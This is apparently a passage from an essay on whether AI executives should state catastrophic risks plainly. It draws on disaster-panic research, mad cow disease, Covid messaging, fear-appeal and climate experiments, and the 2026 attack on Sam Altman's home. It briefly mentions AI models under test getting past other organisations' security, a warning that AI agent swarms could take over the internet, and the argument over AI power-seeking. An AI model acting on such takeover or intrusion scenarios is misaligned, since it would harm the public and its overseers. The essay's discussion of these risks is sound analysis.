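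Garrity warned that the longer a finding waited, the more likely somebody else would get there first. The ledger may already show this happening, since it listed two duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 in November. If attackers can make the same discovery, silence protects users less each week.

凤凰网's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the rest of the policy. Anthropic will call in an outside coordinator if maintainers don't reply within 15 days, down from 30. It will wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45. If attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline remains seven days. Critical infrastructure and flaws that require a change to a technical standard can have longer by agreement.

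The policy also covers old reports. Maintainers who have already overrun the 90 days on a high or critical flaw get 30 more, and from 1 January Anthropic will publish any that remain unfixed. That will put pressure on companies that have ignored a report. It may do less for volunteers, because cutting the deadline to a third won't make a maintainer with 45 reports to read work three times as fast.

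## Would plain warnings cause panic?

The panic argument is that ordinary people who heard how bad things might get would do more damage than the danger itself, so a responsible leader tells them less. This differs from the reason for keeping quiet about a bioweapon or an unpatched software flaw, which is what an attacker might do.

Disaster films have repeated the idea that plain warnings cause panic for decades. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) traces the plot to *Panic in the Streets*, a 1950 film in which officials hide a looming catastrophe from the people of New Orleans. Around the same time, sociologists began studying how people behave in real disasters, and they have found very little panic.

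### What disaster researchers have found

These researchers identify panic by what people do rather than how frightened they feel. In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) gives the extreme example of parents who abandon small children to save themselves.

In 1977 a fire killed at least 160 people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, where about 1,200 people were in the main show room. In *Panic*, Clarke (2002) recounts the sociologist Norris Johnson's study of the fire. Most customers filed calmly towards the exits. Once smoke and flames reached the room, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they didn't strike the people in front of them or drag them aside. Clarke thinks panic probably caused none of the deaths. The building's layout was bad for an emergency, and more people would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner.

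Survivors of other disasters tell similar stories. When an airliner crashed and burned at Little Rock in 1999, smoke filled the cabin until people could barely see or breathe. One passenger remembered people standing in single file without pushing. Another said that "panic set in", then described pulling at an exit with several other men to widen it and letting six to eight people out before him. Clarke suspects that survivors who use the word "panic" are usually describing how frightened they felt.

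Quarantelli co-founded the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, which has studied disasters since the mid-twentieth century. He told Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies he would struggle to cite more than "a very few marginal instances" of anything he could call panic.

That is impressive, but it isn't a measured rate. Clarke admits that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so there is no statistical proof that panic is rare. He also accepts that it happens, as when American bombers set Tokyo on fire in the Second World War and some people fled out of control. A narrow definition also makes panic easier to rule out. By 2001 Quarantelli doubted that the term had any scientific use. The title of a recent review, Aguirre's *Can We Agree on Panic?* (2025), suggests that sociologists still disagree about it.

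Fires and crashes show how people behave in danger, but false alarms are a better test of a warning because people are reacting only to the warning. The most famous is the 1938 American radio drama about an invasion from Mars. According to Quarantelli, only 12% of the audience found the idea even remotely believable. The drama supposedly sent crowds running into the streets, but the standard book about the broadcast took its stories of people fleeing wildly from newspapers, and most of those stories were sensationalised.

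Swedish researchers later studied a similar case more carefully. A radio station had broadcast a fictional news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant, with radioactive clouds drifting over southern Sweden. Within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. The researchers surveyed the audience and found that fewer than 10% had believed the programme at all and fewer than 1% had done anything about it. Nobody in the survey had fled. In 2005 an emergency alert mistakenly told everyone in Connecticut to leave the state at once. People mostly changed the channel or looked for confirmation.

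These cases are reassuring about the public, but slightly less than they seem, because most of the audience didn't believe the alarm. We learn little from them about how people act when they believe a warning. They do suggest that someone who wants to warn the public should worry at least as much about being ignored as about causing panic.

### When officials fear the public

Leaders expect panic even though it is rare. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) examines the people in charge, who may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves. The term "elite panic" has come to cover all three, and particularly officials who are so afraid of disorder that they withhold information or turn to policing when people need help. After the 1964 Alaska earthquake, the Anchorage police thought a crime wave was inevitable, so they suspended search and rescue and hurriedly deputised people to deal with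 it. Most residents were busy helping with the emergency.

Clarke and Chess draw on many examples, including their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", which is about right, because a collection of cases in which officials were wrong to fear the public doesn't show how often officials were right.

Still, the cases show how fear of panic does damage. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Clarke, the utility's representatives hid the severity of the accident from the public, and even from government officials, hoping to "ease the level of panic and concern". Fear of public panic is no reason to hide a reactor's condition from the officials who may have to order an evacuation, or to hide an AI system's dangers from the company's regulator.

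The reassurance didn't work either. Pell (2020), in *Three Mile Island and lessons in crisis communication*, blames the company's blunders for creating mistrust and letting misinformation spread. Sandman covered the accident for a journalism review in *At Three Mile Island* (1979), and in a later summary of the article he recalls that the public didn't panic "but everyone keeps thinking it will".

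Sandman later advised governments on how to talk about risk. His clients often wanted people to take precautions, but not if that meant frightening anybody. Sandman and Lanard (2003) call this "fear of fear" and trace it to two worries. Officials rightly expect critics to attack them for scaring people. They also assume that frightened people will stay frightened and find it unbearable, which is a mistake. An executive who says he is protecting the public from panic may sincerely believe it while worrying mostly about his own reputation.

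### Does this apply to AI?

Most of this research is about fires, floods, earthquakes and bombs. According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, people usually panic only when they believe they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the ways out seem to be closing fast, running looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. People who see no way out at all, such as the crew of a sunken submarine, tend not to panic.

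A warning that AI might cause a catastrophe within a few years meets none of these conditions except perhaps the last. People would have no exit to rush for, so panic in the strict sense is even less likely than in a burning building. But a leader who worries about "panic" may have other reactions in mind, and disaster research covers some of them poorly.

Bank runs are the clearest example. Quarantelli sets financial panics aside and leaves them mostly to economists. Once enough people withdraw their money, the bank may fail, so even a calm, rational customer has a reason to join the queue. Before 2000, many people feared that computers would mishandle the new date, and Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, worried that people would rush to withdraw their money, according to Clarke. An AI executive who announced that a model could break into one named bank tomorrow might start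 a run even if the warning were true, which is a good reason to tell the bank and its regulator first. A warning about what AI may be able to do next year gives customers much less to act on.

The research also offers little evidence about threats that last for years. Clarke thinks people in disasters behave well partly because a shared outside threat creates "a sense of 'we-ness'". Neighbours in a flood can all see the danger, but AI risk is abstract and experts disagree about whether it is real, so there is no obvious reason to expect the same solidarity.

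AI companies are also much easier to blame than the weather. People can take revenge on a company or the person who runs it, which they can't do to an earthquake. Three Mile Island and the Swedish broadcast both concerned man-made dangers, and neither produced the panic that people expected, but each was a brief alarm about a single power plant.

### Mad cow disease

Mad cow disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), is a better comparison for a slow, uncertain, man-made danger. This fatal brain disease spread through British cattle because farmers fed them recycled animal protein. For years the government told the public that beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 it announced that the disease had probably passed to people. The agriculture minister told Parliament that Britain had had 85 definite or probable human cases by October 2000, and that 80 of those people had died (Brown,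 2000, *Statement by the Rt. Hon Nick Brown*).

He was presenting the results of a public inquiry that had taken nearly three years. The inquiry concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk to people was remote, so they were "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction". The inquiry found that the "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". When the truth came out, the public felt betrayed and stopped trusting what the government said about risk.

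The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) states that the government failed to tell people that the perceived likelihood of a danger to humans had changed, although it did not conceal the growing scientific knowledge that cast doubt on its early assumptions. This is like an AI company publishing its test results but withholding its judgement of the risk. Few members of the public could have worked out that judgement from papers on cattle disease.

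Some official statements also said beef was safe without adding that this depended on the meat trade following precautions, which were there in case the disease could infect humans. The public took these statements to mean that the disease couldn't infect them.

The silence weakened the precautions too. According to the passages that Brown read to Parliament, nobody had explained the possible risk to humans to the people who had to carry out and enforce the protective rules. Many of them believed that BSE was no threat to human life, and this affected how rigorously they applied the rules. An AI company leader who plays down a danger to calm the public will also calm the inspectors, engineers and lawmakers who are supposed to deal with it.

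Avoiding panic may not have been the only aim. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* described the campaign as an effort to prevent consumer panic and protect beef exports. The inquiry found, however, that the agriculture ministry had not made a policy of favouring producers at consumers' expense. Officials with either motive would have said that beef was safe, so a shopper in 1990 couldn't have known from that statement which motive was behind it.

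A statement that left out its own conditions would have misled people however the science had turned out. If BSE had turned out to be harmless to people, the campaign might now look like good sense that saved thousands of farms, but that judgement would rest on hindsight. Candour would certainly have led some people to stop eating beef. A reasonable person might do that on hearing that a food carries a small and uncertain chance of a fatal disease, so it wouldn't have been panic.

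### Covid, and an experiment on openness

Some leaders admitted that they had played down Covid-19 to avoid panic. On 19 March 2020, President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview that he liked to play the virus down because he didn't want to create a panic. In February he had told Woodward that it was deadlier than a bad flu. The public learned of both remarks in September. New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, urged people early in the pandemic to go about their lives, and later said he had wanted to avoid panic.

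Both men held back how worried people should be, which people needed to know to decide whether to visit an elderly parent. Neither was withholding anything that could help someone do harm. Trump was also running for re-election, so he had an obvious interest in good news. His remark shows that he thought avoiding panic was an acceptable excuse, but it is poor evidence that this was his real reason and no evidence that people would have panicked.

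Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues directly tested part of this question in experiments on more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. The experiments, published in 2021 and summarised in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, compared vague, reassuring messages about a Covid-19 vaccine with messages that openly described good or bad features of it. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

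Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

The experiments measured survey answers soon after a single message about a new vaccine. They don't show how years of alarming messages about a possible catastrophe would affect trust, particularly if the predicted harm never arrives. They do give some support to the fear of candour, because people who heard bad news became less willing to do what the authorities wanted. In public health, that reluctance leaves people less protected. The equivalent for an AI company is a public less willing to accept its products, which hurts the company and may or may not hurt anyone else.

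### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the American public heard plain warnings about AI in quick succession. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that two former Anthropic safety researchers said publicly that the threat to human existence was getting too little attention. Days later, Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had got past other organisations' security.

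In *Some of All Fears*, the writer Andrew Sharp (2026) calls all this irresponsible. He complains that AI leaders project their own anxiety onto the whole world, and that millions of people who are too busy to follow the subject are "understandably freaked out". A listener had criticized him for not speaking up for ordinary people terrified by AI risk, but Sharp thinks it is kinder to tell them to relax. He recalls that in 2019 Amodei and other OpenAI researchers thought GPT-2 was too dangerous to release.

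He is right that fear is itself a harm. A parent who lies awake over a false prediction has suffered for nothing, even if she goes to work as usual the next morning. A speaker therefore owes people some care about how sure he is, but that is a reason to be accurate, not vague. If the danger is real, the parent can use the information when she votes, writes to a representative or decides which companies to trust.

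Sharp also calls the leaders' fears "vague and unfalsifiable", and his own essay supports the case for detail. He answers specific warnings by pointing out that many banks keep backup records offline and that launching a nuclear missile takes several people. Those replies may or may not be enough, but a frightened reader can look into them. Nobody can offer that kind of reassurance to someone who has only heard that AI might end everything.

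Surveys show that the public was already uneasy about AI. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports figures from Stanford's annual AI report, published in April. Across the countries surveyed, 52% of people said in 2025 that AI products and services made them nervous, up two percentage points. In the United States, 64% did. Nearly two-thirds of Americans expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Another survey, cited by Platformer the same month, found that AI was gaining importance for voters faster than any other issue.

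A two-point rise is small for a year in which Amodei predicted huge job losses and OpenAI warned publicly of catastrophic risks. But it is a worldwide average, and many of the people surveyed will never have heard of either warning. All of these surveys also came before September, so they can't show how people reacted to the newest and bluntest statements. Measuring that would require asking similar samples the same question before and after those statements.

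Even a large jump in worry after September would not be evidence of panic, which would show up as people emptying bank accounts, hoarding food or leaving cities. Worry about AI is also not the same as fear of extinction. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, American pessimism about AI mostly comes from nearer concerns, such as automation at work and damage to human relationships. Most of that pessimism would remain if executives said less about catastrophe.

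Some of the public's response has been orderly. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions a town of about 12,000 people near St. Louis whose council approved a data center, one of the large computing sites that AI depends on. At the next election, residents voted out every incumbent on the ballot.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The best evidence for caution is an attack by one person. According to federal charges, a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco early on 10 April 2026, then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested him at the headquarters with a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document. Prosecutors say that in the document he wrote of humanity's "impending extinction" by AI, said he planned to kill Altman and listed the names of other AI chief executives. A blog under his name had also discussed extinction. These are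 allegations, and The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the FBI had not finished its work on the blog.

Days before the petrol bomb attack, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data center, and left a note reading "No data centers". A group at Princeton University counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers. Two days after the petrol bomb attack, two people allegedly fired a gun at Altman's house from a car. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that it was unclear whether they had meant to target him, and OpenAI said the shooting was unrelated, according to Platformer.

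Altman linked the attack to a moment of "great anxiety" about AI (Semafor, 2026, *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI*). Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, blamed "doomers", writing that they should look hard at what they had "helped incite". People replied that AI executives had predicted disaster themselves. Platformer made the same reply to Altman at more length, with examples from as far back as 2014, when Elon Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon. The column concluded that the industry had "co-created" the public's dislike of AI by telling people for years that AI was coming and was dangerous.

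That is a fair charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't answer Altman's worry. If executives and their critics have both been using language that could move an unstable person to violence, they might all have a reason to stop. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, came closest to granting this. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that blaming the AI safety community was wrong, but also that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action. Someone certain that a few named men are about to kill everybody may conclude that almost anything is permissible to stop them.

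Research on panic doesn't settle whether warnings could lead to violence, because it describes how most people behave and violence depends on a very small number. If, to use invented figures, a warning reached 100 million people and left one in ten million ready to attack somebody, there would be ten dangerous people. A survey of a thousand adults would almost certainly miss all of them, and the public as a whole would look calm.

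The same arithmetic makes vagueness a poor remedy. Those ten people have been able to read warnings about extinction for more than a decade, some of them from Altman, so if one executive becomes vague now, they can still find almost all of the same material. Vague warnings can also be among the most frightening. "Lights out for all of us" gives a listener no probability and nothing to do about it. A statement that puts the risk at one in ten and explains which safeguards would lower it is harder to read as proof that extinction is coming. Nobody seems to have tested whether such wording makes violence less likely, but it more accurately describes what most of these executives say they believe.

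But withholding a risk judgement from 100 million people to influence ten of them leaves the rest less able to vote on the subject. Platformer argues that people who believe they can rein in AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence. This is a columnist's opinion, though a plausible one. If it is right, keeping the public uninformed could make attacks more likely.

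The firebombing gives leaders good reason to speak carefully. They can condemn violence, avoid calling rivals murderers and say how uncertain they are. They also have a right to guards and to keep their home addresses private. They can take all these precautions and still say how likely they think a catastrophe is.

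## Does frank talk of catastrophe make people give up?

People who hear that a catastrophe is coming might give up rather than panic. Amodei raised this worry when he called belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling. The risk that people will give up is a better reason for careful language than the risk of panic, because psychologists have identified conditions in which frightening messages fail.

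People who give this reason tend to merge three claims: that frightening messages fail because listeners ignore them, that they leave listeners hopeless, and, most boldly, that predicting doom helps to bring it about. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the first two don't fit together well, since somebody who ignores a warning has no reason to despair over it.

### How a prediction of doom could come true

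Suppose a river is rising beside a village, and it will take 60 people with sandbags to save the flood wall. 80 people plan to come, but a neighbour tells everyone that the wall will fail whatever they do. If 10 people believe him and stay at home, 70 turn up and the wall holds. If 30 believe him, only 50 turn up and the village floods. The flood he predicted then happens even though he was wrong that nobody could prevent it, so a false belief can be self-fulfilling.

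His prediction comes true only if his listeners think the flood is certain, not just likely, and respond by giving up instead of working harder. Enough of them must give up to make a difference, with nobody else able to take their place. If he had said that the wall would fail unless 60 people came, he would have been just as alarming, and he might have brought out some of the villagers who had planned to stay in.

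The people who can help reduce the danger from AI include safety researchers, company staff, lawmakers and voters. Amodei doesn't say whose despair would do the damage. Some of the people most worried about extinction are also working hard to prevent it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* against using extinction messages on the public, but they write that people in AI safety "were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They suspect that such people are unusual.

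Fatalism can also take hold inside the companies. Amodei opens his essay by calling humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". In his reply, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz reads him as saying that other developers will go ahead regardless of what Anthropic does. If the leaders of five companies each keep building because they are sure the other four will, they will all turn out to be right. Only a few people need to hold this belief for it to come true, because they control what the companies do. Amodei has since asked the industry to slow down, so he evidently doesn't think its pace is fixed.

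Amodei also describes how talk of doom could come true without making anyone give up. AI models are trained on many stories in which AI rebels against humanity, and he suggests, as one possibility among several, that those stories could shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour. This possibility gives executives little reason to be vague in interviews, because one more warning adds almost nothing to decades of science fiction, and AI companies choose what text to train their models on.

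### When fear leads to action

Much of the research on frightening messages comes from public health, where researchers call them fear appeals. In 1992 the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed a model of how they work that is still one of the most widely used. As *From Emotion to Expression* (2026) summarises it, people who feel threatened are more likely to protect themselves if they also feel able to act, but may deny or avoid the message if they feel helpless. Researchers call the protective response "danger control" and the avoidant one, which deals only with the feeling, "fear control".

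A smoker who reads about lung cancer may call a free clinic if the article gives its number, but one who has tried to quit six times and sees only the death rate may stop reading.

Turning the page is slightly different from fatalism. A fatalist accepts the warning and concludes that nothing will help, while a person controlling their fear may stop believing the warning or stop listening to it. Neither acts, but a researcher who only asked people how worried they were could mistake avoidance for calm and couldn't identify the fatalists.

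Reviews that pool many experiments mostly support fear appeals. Witte and Allen concluded in 2000 that strong fear appeals with clear solutions change attitudes and behaviour more than weak or unclear messages do. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a larger 2015 review by Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals shift attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction, particularly in certain circumstances. Fear also seems to work better when the message asks for a single action, such as getting a vaccination, than for a repeated one. This is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes to use fear to build years of political pressure, but fear may still help with single actions such as signing a petition.

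*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute over whether fear appeals work, in which even health organisations disagree. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work. Kok and colleagues argue that they are effective only in very rare cases, and other opponents say that they provoke defensive reactions. When Nyhan and colleagues showed people images of sick children to encourage vaccination, belief in the false link between vaccines and autism went up.

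Researchers also measure what people say far more often than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that people who saw the frightening version of a flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated.

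So the claim that frightening messages don't work is too strong. They often change minds, though it is much less clear how often they change behaviour. Health is also a favourable case, because people can usually do something to protect themselves, such as getting an injection, and there is no equivalent for an AI catastrophe.

### The climate experiments

Climate change is a closer comparison. It is slow and enormous, and one person can do little about it. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the messages or to a control group, which read a passage from a literary text. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious number-checking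 task. Participants could complete up to eight pages of the task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

| Outcome | Message that raised it most | Change compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making the problem feel closer | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Stirring up negative emotions | 12.1% |
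| Trees planted | None | No message helped, and several seemed to reduce planting |

The gloomy message did best at getting people to share information, but it also seemed to make them plant fewer trees. Fatalism could explain this, but three other messages also seemed to reduce planting, and two of them, the letter to the future and an invitation to work together, aren't especially bleak. The messages that reduced planting also took longest to complete, so participants may have run out of patience with the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for completion time, five messages increased planting, though the gloomy one was not among them. The experiment therefore leaves open whether gloom makes people try less.

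Its results for sceptics are a better argument for caution. Among people whose initial belief in climate change was very low to moderate, the gloomy message seemed to reduce support for climate policies. They were a minority, since initial belief averaged about 86 out of 100. Far fewer people are convinced of AI catastrophe, so an AI executive may be talking mostly to the kind of people for whom the gloomy message backfired. Still, sceptics who turn against a policy after a frightening message have probably rejected the message without necessarily despairing.

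In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), Vlasceanu and another large team later tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans to encourage public, political and financial advocacy on climate. The most consistently effective message was that people can achieve something together and that taking part feels good. It raised advocacy by up to ten percentage points. This fits Witte's model, except that the useful belief is about what a group can do. That helps in the case of AI, because almost nobody could believe that acting alone would be enough.

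Strong feeling without that belief may achieve little. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes an experiment in which American parents read letters written as if from the future, in some cases from their own child. The letters made them feel more for people living in 2050, but didn't detectably change their support for climate policy or their donations. The experiment also didn't show that the letters made parents hopeless.

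### What researchers have tested about AI

The largest AI experiments tested a different objection, that talk of extinction makes people care less about present problems such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read five news items about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or read none.

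The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction. The effect disappeared in the next, larger experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these results leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

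Hoes and Gilardi list 19 outcomes they measured across the three experiments, including signing a petition and supporting AI regulation. Hopelessness is not among them, and the article reports only the results that bear on distraction.

Other researchers have asked which messages make people want to act. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a list of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best overall, and messages about existential risk came last. The researchers think this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

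They didn't test those explanations, and the one about death fits their results poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also about dying, did better than messages about inequality. They also mention *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did mobilise people, and attribute its success to living memories of the Second World War. If they're right, a message about mass death can move people who can picture it.

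A British trial supports the same conclusion. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the group's index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

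A low ranking doesn't show that a message makes people give up. Photographs of elderly donkeys may raise less money for a charity than photographs of puppies, but still more than no photograph at all. To show that extinction messages discourage people, researchers would have to find that readers were less willing to act than similar people who had read nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues had no such comparison group, and the post about the British trial doesn't report that comparison.

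The bluntest message anyone has tested may be a March 2026 talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people taken before and after the talk. Afterwards, the median attendee put the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment at 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

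People who thought nothing could help would have little reason to call the problem a priority, so this is weak evidence against fatalism. It is weak because the audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and Soares is a co-author of the book. Answers given straight after a talk also don't show what anyone did the following month.

No published experiment seems to have tested fatalism about AI properly. Before launching its trial, Social Change Lab wrote in its Manifund funding pitch, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that there was "virtually no empirical research" on how to mobilise people around AI governance. A good test would randomly give some people a plain estimate of the danger, others the same estimate with something to do about it, others a vague warning, and others nothing. Researchers would ask participants whether they thought the outcome could still be changed,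 then check months later whether they had written to a representative or joined a campaign. The test should also include people whose despair would matter most, such as students deciding whether to work on AI safety. Amodei would have good evidence if the plain estimate left people both more hopeless and less active than those told nothing.

### The argument over "doomerism"

Without that evidence, the dispute about "doomerism" has mostly been about how people treat those they disagree with. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei uses the word as a slur and uses "quasi-religious" to discredit anyone much more worried than he is. Such labels let readers dismiss people for their conclusions without examining their reasoning. Mowshowitz also quotes Harlan Stewart, another critic of the essay, who complains that Amodei never specifies which critics he means. Without names, no particular critic can answer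 the charge.

Amodei rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power because he thinks it treats a vague conceptual argument as proof and wrongly assumes that models pursue a single narrow goal. Mowshowitz calls this a straw man, since power is useful to a system whether it has one goal or a hundred. Calling one side religious doesn't help settle this disagreement about the danger.

Critics have used the same comparison against people with views much like Amodei's. *Big bang, low bar* notes that in 2023 the *Washington Post* quoted critics who said claims about existential risk from AI "sound closer to a religion than research". That June, a *Nature* editorial dismissed such talk as fearmongering, a few weeks after Amodei signed the statement on extinction. If sounding religious were enough to discredit a warning, Amodei's own warning would be discredited too.

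They also disagree about what caused the political backlash. Amodei blames sensationalist voices. Mowshowitz mainly blames a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, along with people's habit of assuming a danger was exaggerated if it hasn't killed them yet. He admits his own side made mistakes, including the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which he opposed at the time. Neither offers much evidence for his version, and both could be partly right.

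His sharpest point is that moderation can go too far: "At some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying." He complains that Amodei writes of "autonomy risks" instead of saying that AI might take over or that everyone might die. A busy official could read a heading about autonomy risks and think it meant a minor equipment fault.

Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about fatalism less than their argument suggests. Mowshowitz writes that some AI systems will inevitably become misaligned by default, which sounds like the belief Amodei condemns. But he adds that if this doesn't end in catastrophe, it will be because people "acted wisely and stopped it". The title of Soares's book also begins with "if", so both writers treat catastrophe as something people can prevent. Amodei's objection applies to people who say catastrophe will happen whatever anyone does, and it would be better if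 he named them.

### Attaching an action

The research suggests that a speaker should state the danger plainly and then tell people what they can do about it. Some recent tests of AI messages support this, although they are weaker evidence than the climate experiments. The consultancy Engagious ran focus groups with liberal and conservative Americans in the summer of 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to the Hugging Face break-in, and discussing a future catastrophe last. Engagious found that this argument for safety guardrails worked with both liberal and conservative men and women.

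Reassurance alone seems to wear off. *UK Compass*, which tested messages about AI in Britain, found that a hopeful vision with no concrete plan and nobody responsible for it did well at first, then "collapsed on reflection". An executive who wants to prevent despair therefore has to offer a remedy that people can examine.

The speaker also has to believe in the remedy. A leader who thinks a proposed law would barely reduce the risk shouldn't present it as a solution just to keep people hopeful. He can say it would help a little and explain what else is needed.

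None of this is a reason to be vague about how large the danger is. In Witte's model, people shut out a warning when they feel helpless, and vagueness about the size of the threat doesn't give them anything more they can do. It may even make things worse, because a listener who can't tell whether the speaker means one chance in a thousand or one in two can't judge whether a proposed safeguard is anywhere near enough. None of these experiments appears to have compared a numerical estimate with a vague one, so executives can't cite them to defend vagueness.

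Amodei follows about half of this advice. He says people can overcome the risks if they act "decisively and carefully", calls the odds good, and proposes specific measures. But he writes that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", and he says misalignment has a "measurable probability" without giving a number there. Good odds could mean 60% or 99%, and a voter might reasonably want very different laws in each case.

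## What other motives would produce the same silence?

Fear of helping attackers doesn't explain why an executive leaves out a probability, and the evidence on panic and fatalism does little to justify it. His company may instead be guarding trade secrets, avoiding lawsuits, reassuring investors or trying not to annoy the government, or he may not know the probability.

Suppose a café owner won't tell customers what is in her sauce. She may be protecting her recipe. She may also be afraid that a customer who fell ill will sue, trying to sell the business, or hoping the health inspector stays away. Or she may not know what is in it, because she buys it ready-made and has never read the label. Customers get the same answer in every case, "we don't discuss ingredients", but protecting a recipe is no reason to refuse to say whether the sauce contains nuts.

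An AI company's motives also lead it to leave out different things.

| Motive | What the company would leave out | What it could still say freely |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Model size, training data, training methods, the abilities of unreleased models | How often its safeguards fail, how worried its leaders are |
| Legal exposure | Accidents, internal warnings, who knew about them and when | Forecasts about AI in general |
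| Investor relations | Signs of delayed products, large liabilities or profits given up for safety | Warnings that make its products sound powerful |
| Political caution | Opinions that would anger the government, calls for rules it opposes | Technical results that few politicians read |
| Uncertainty | Probabilities and dates | The evidence it has, and how unsure it is |

Real cases seldom fit a single row, because a company can have several motives at once and its executives may disagree about which matters most. A selfish motive doesn't make silence wrong. A bank that keeps its vault plans secret is protecting both its profits and its customers' savings. Silence can also be wrong when the people keeping it are sincere. The British officials who played down mad cow disease believed the risk was remote, but the public still needed to hear about it.

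### OpenAI from GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but declined to release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a much smaller version first, then larger ones in May and August. In November it released the full model, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

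Trade secrecy explains this delay poorly. OpenAI withheld the training data and code, but it published the model's size and design, and by August two recent graduates had built their own version with about $50,000 worth of computing. A company mainly worried about rivals would not have published so much. OpenAI had said from the start that others could reproduce the work, and that it wanted to give people time to discuss the problem.

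The lack of misuse is hard to interpret because the danger may have been small all along, or the slow release may have given people time to prepare. Either way, the public lost little from the nine-month delay, so OpenAI's decision could have been sensible even though the harm it feared didn't appear.

Four years later, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, OpenAI withheld details of the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. That week Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more powerful.

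His answer fits what OpenAI left out. Knowing how many processors trained GPT-4 wouldn't help anyone misuse it, but it would help a competitor build something similar. OpenAI was much more open about what GPT-4 could do wrong than about how to build it. Its system card, published with the report, described dangerous answers that early versions of the model had given.

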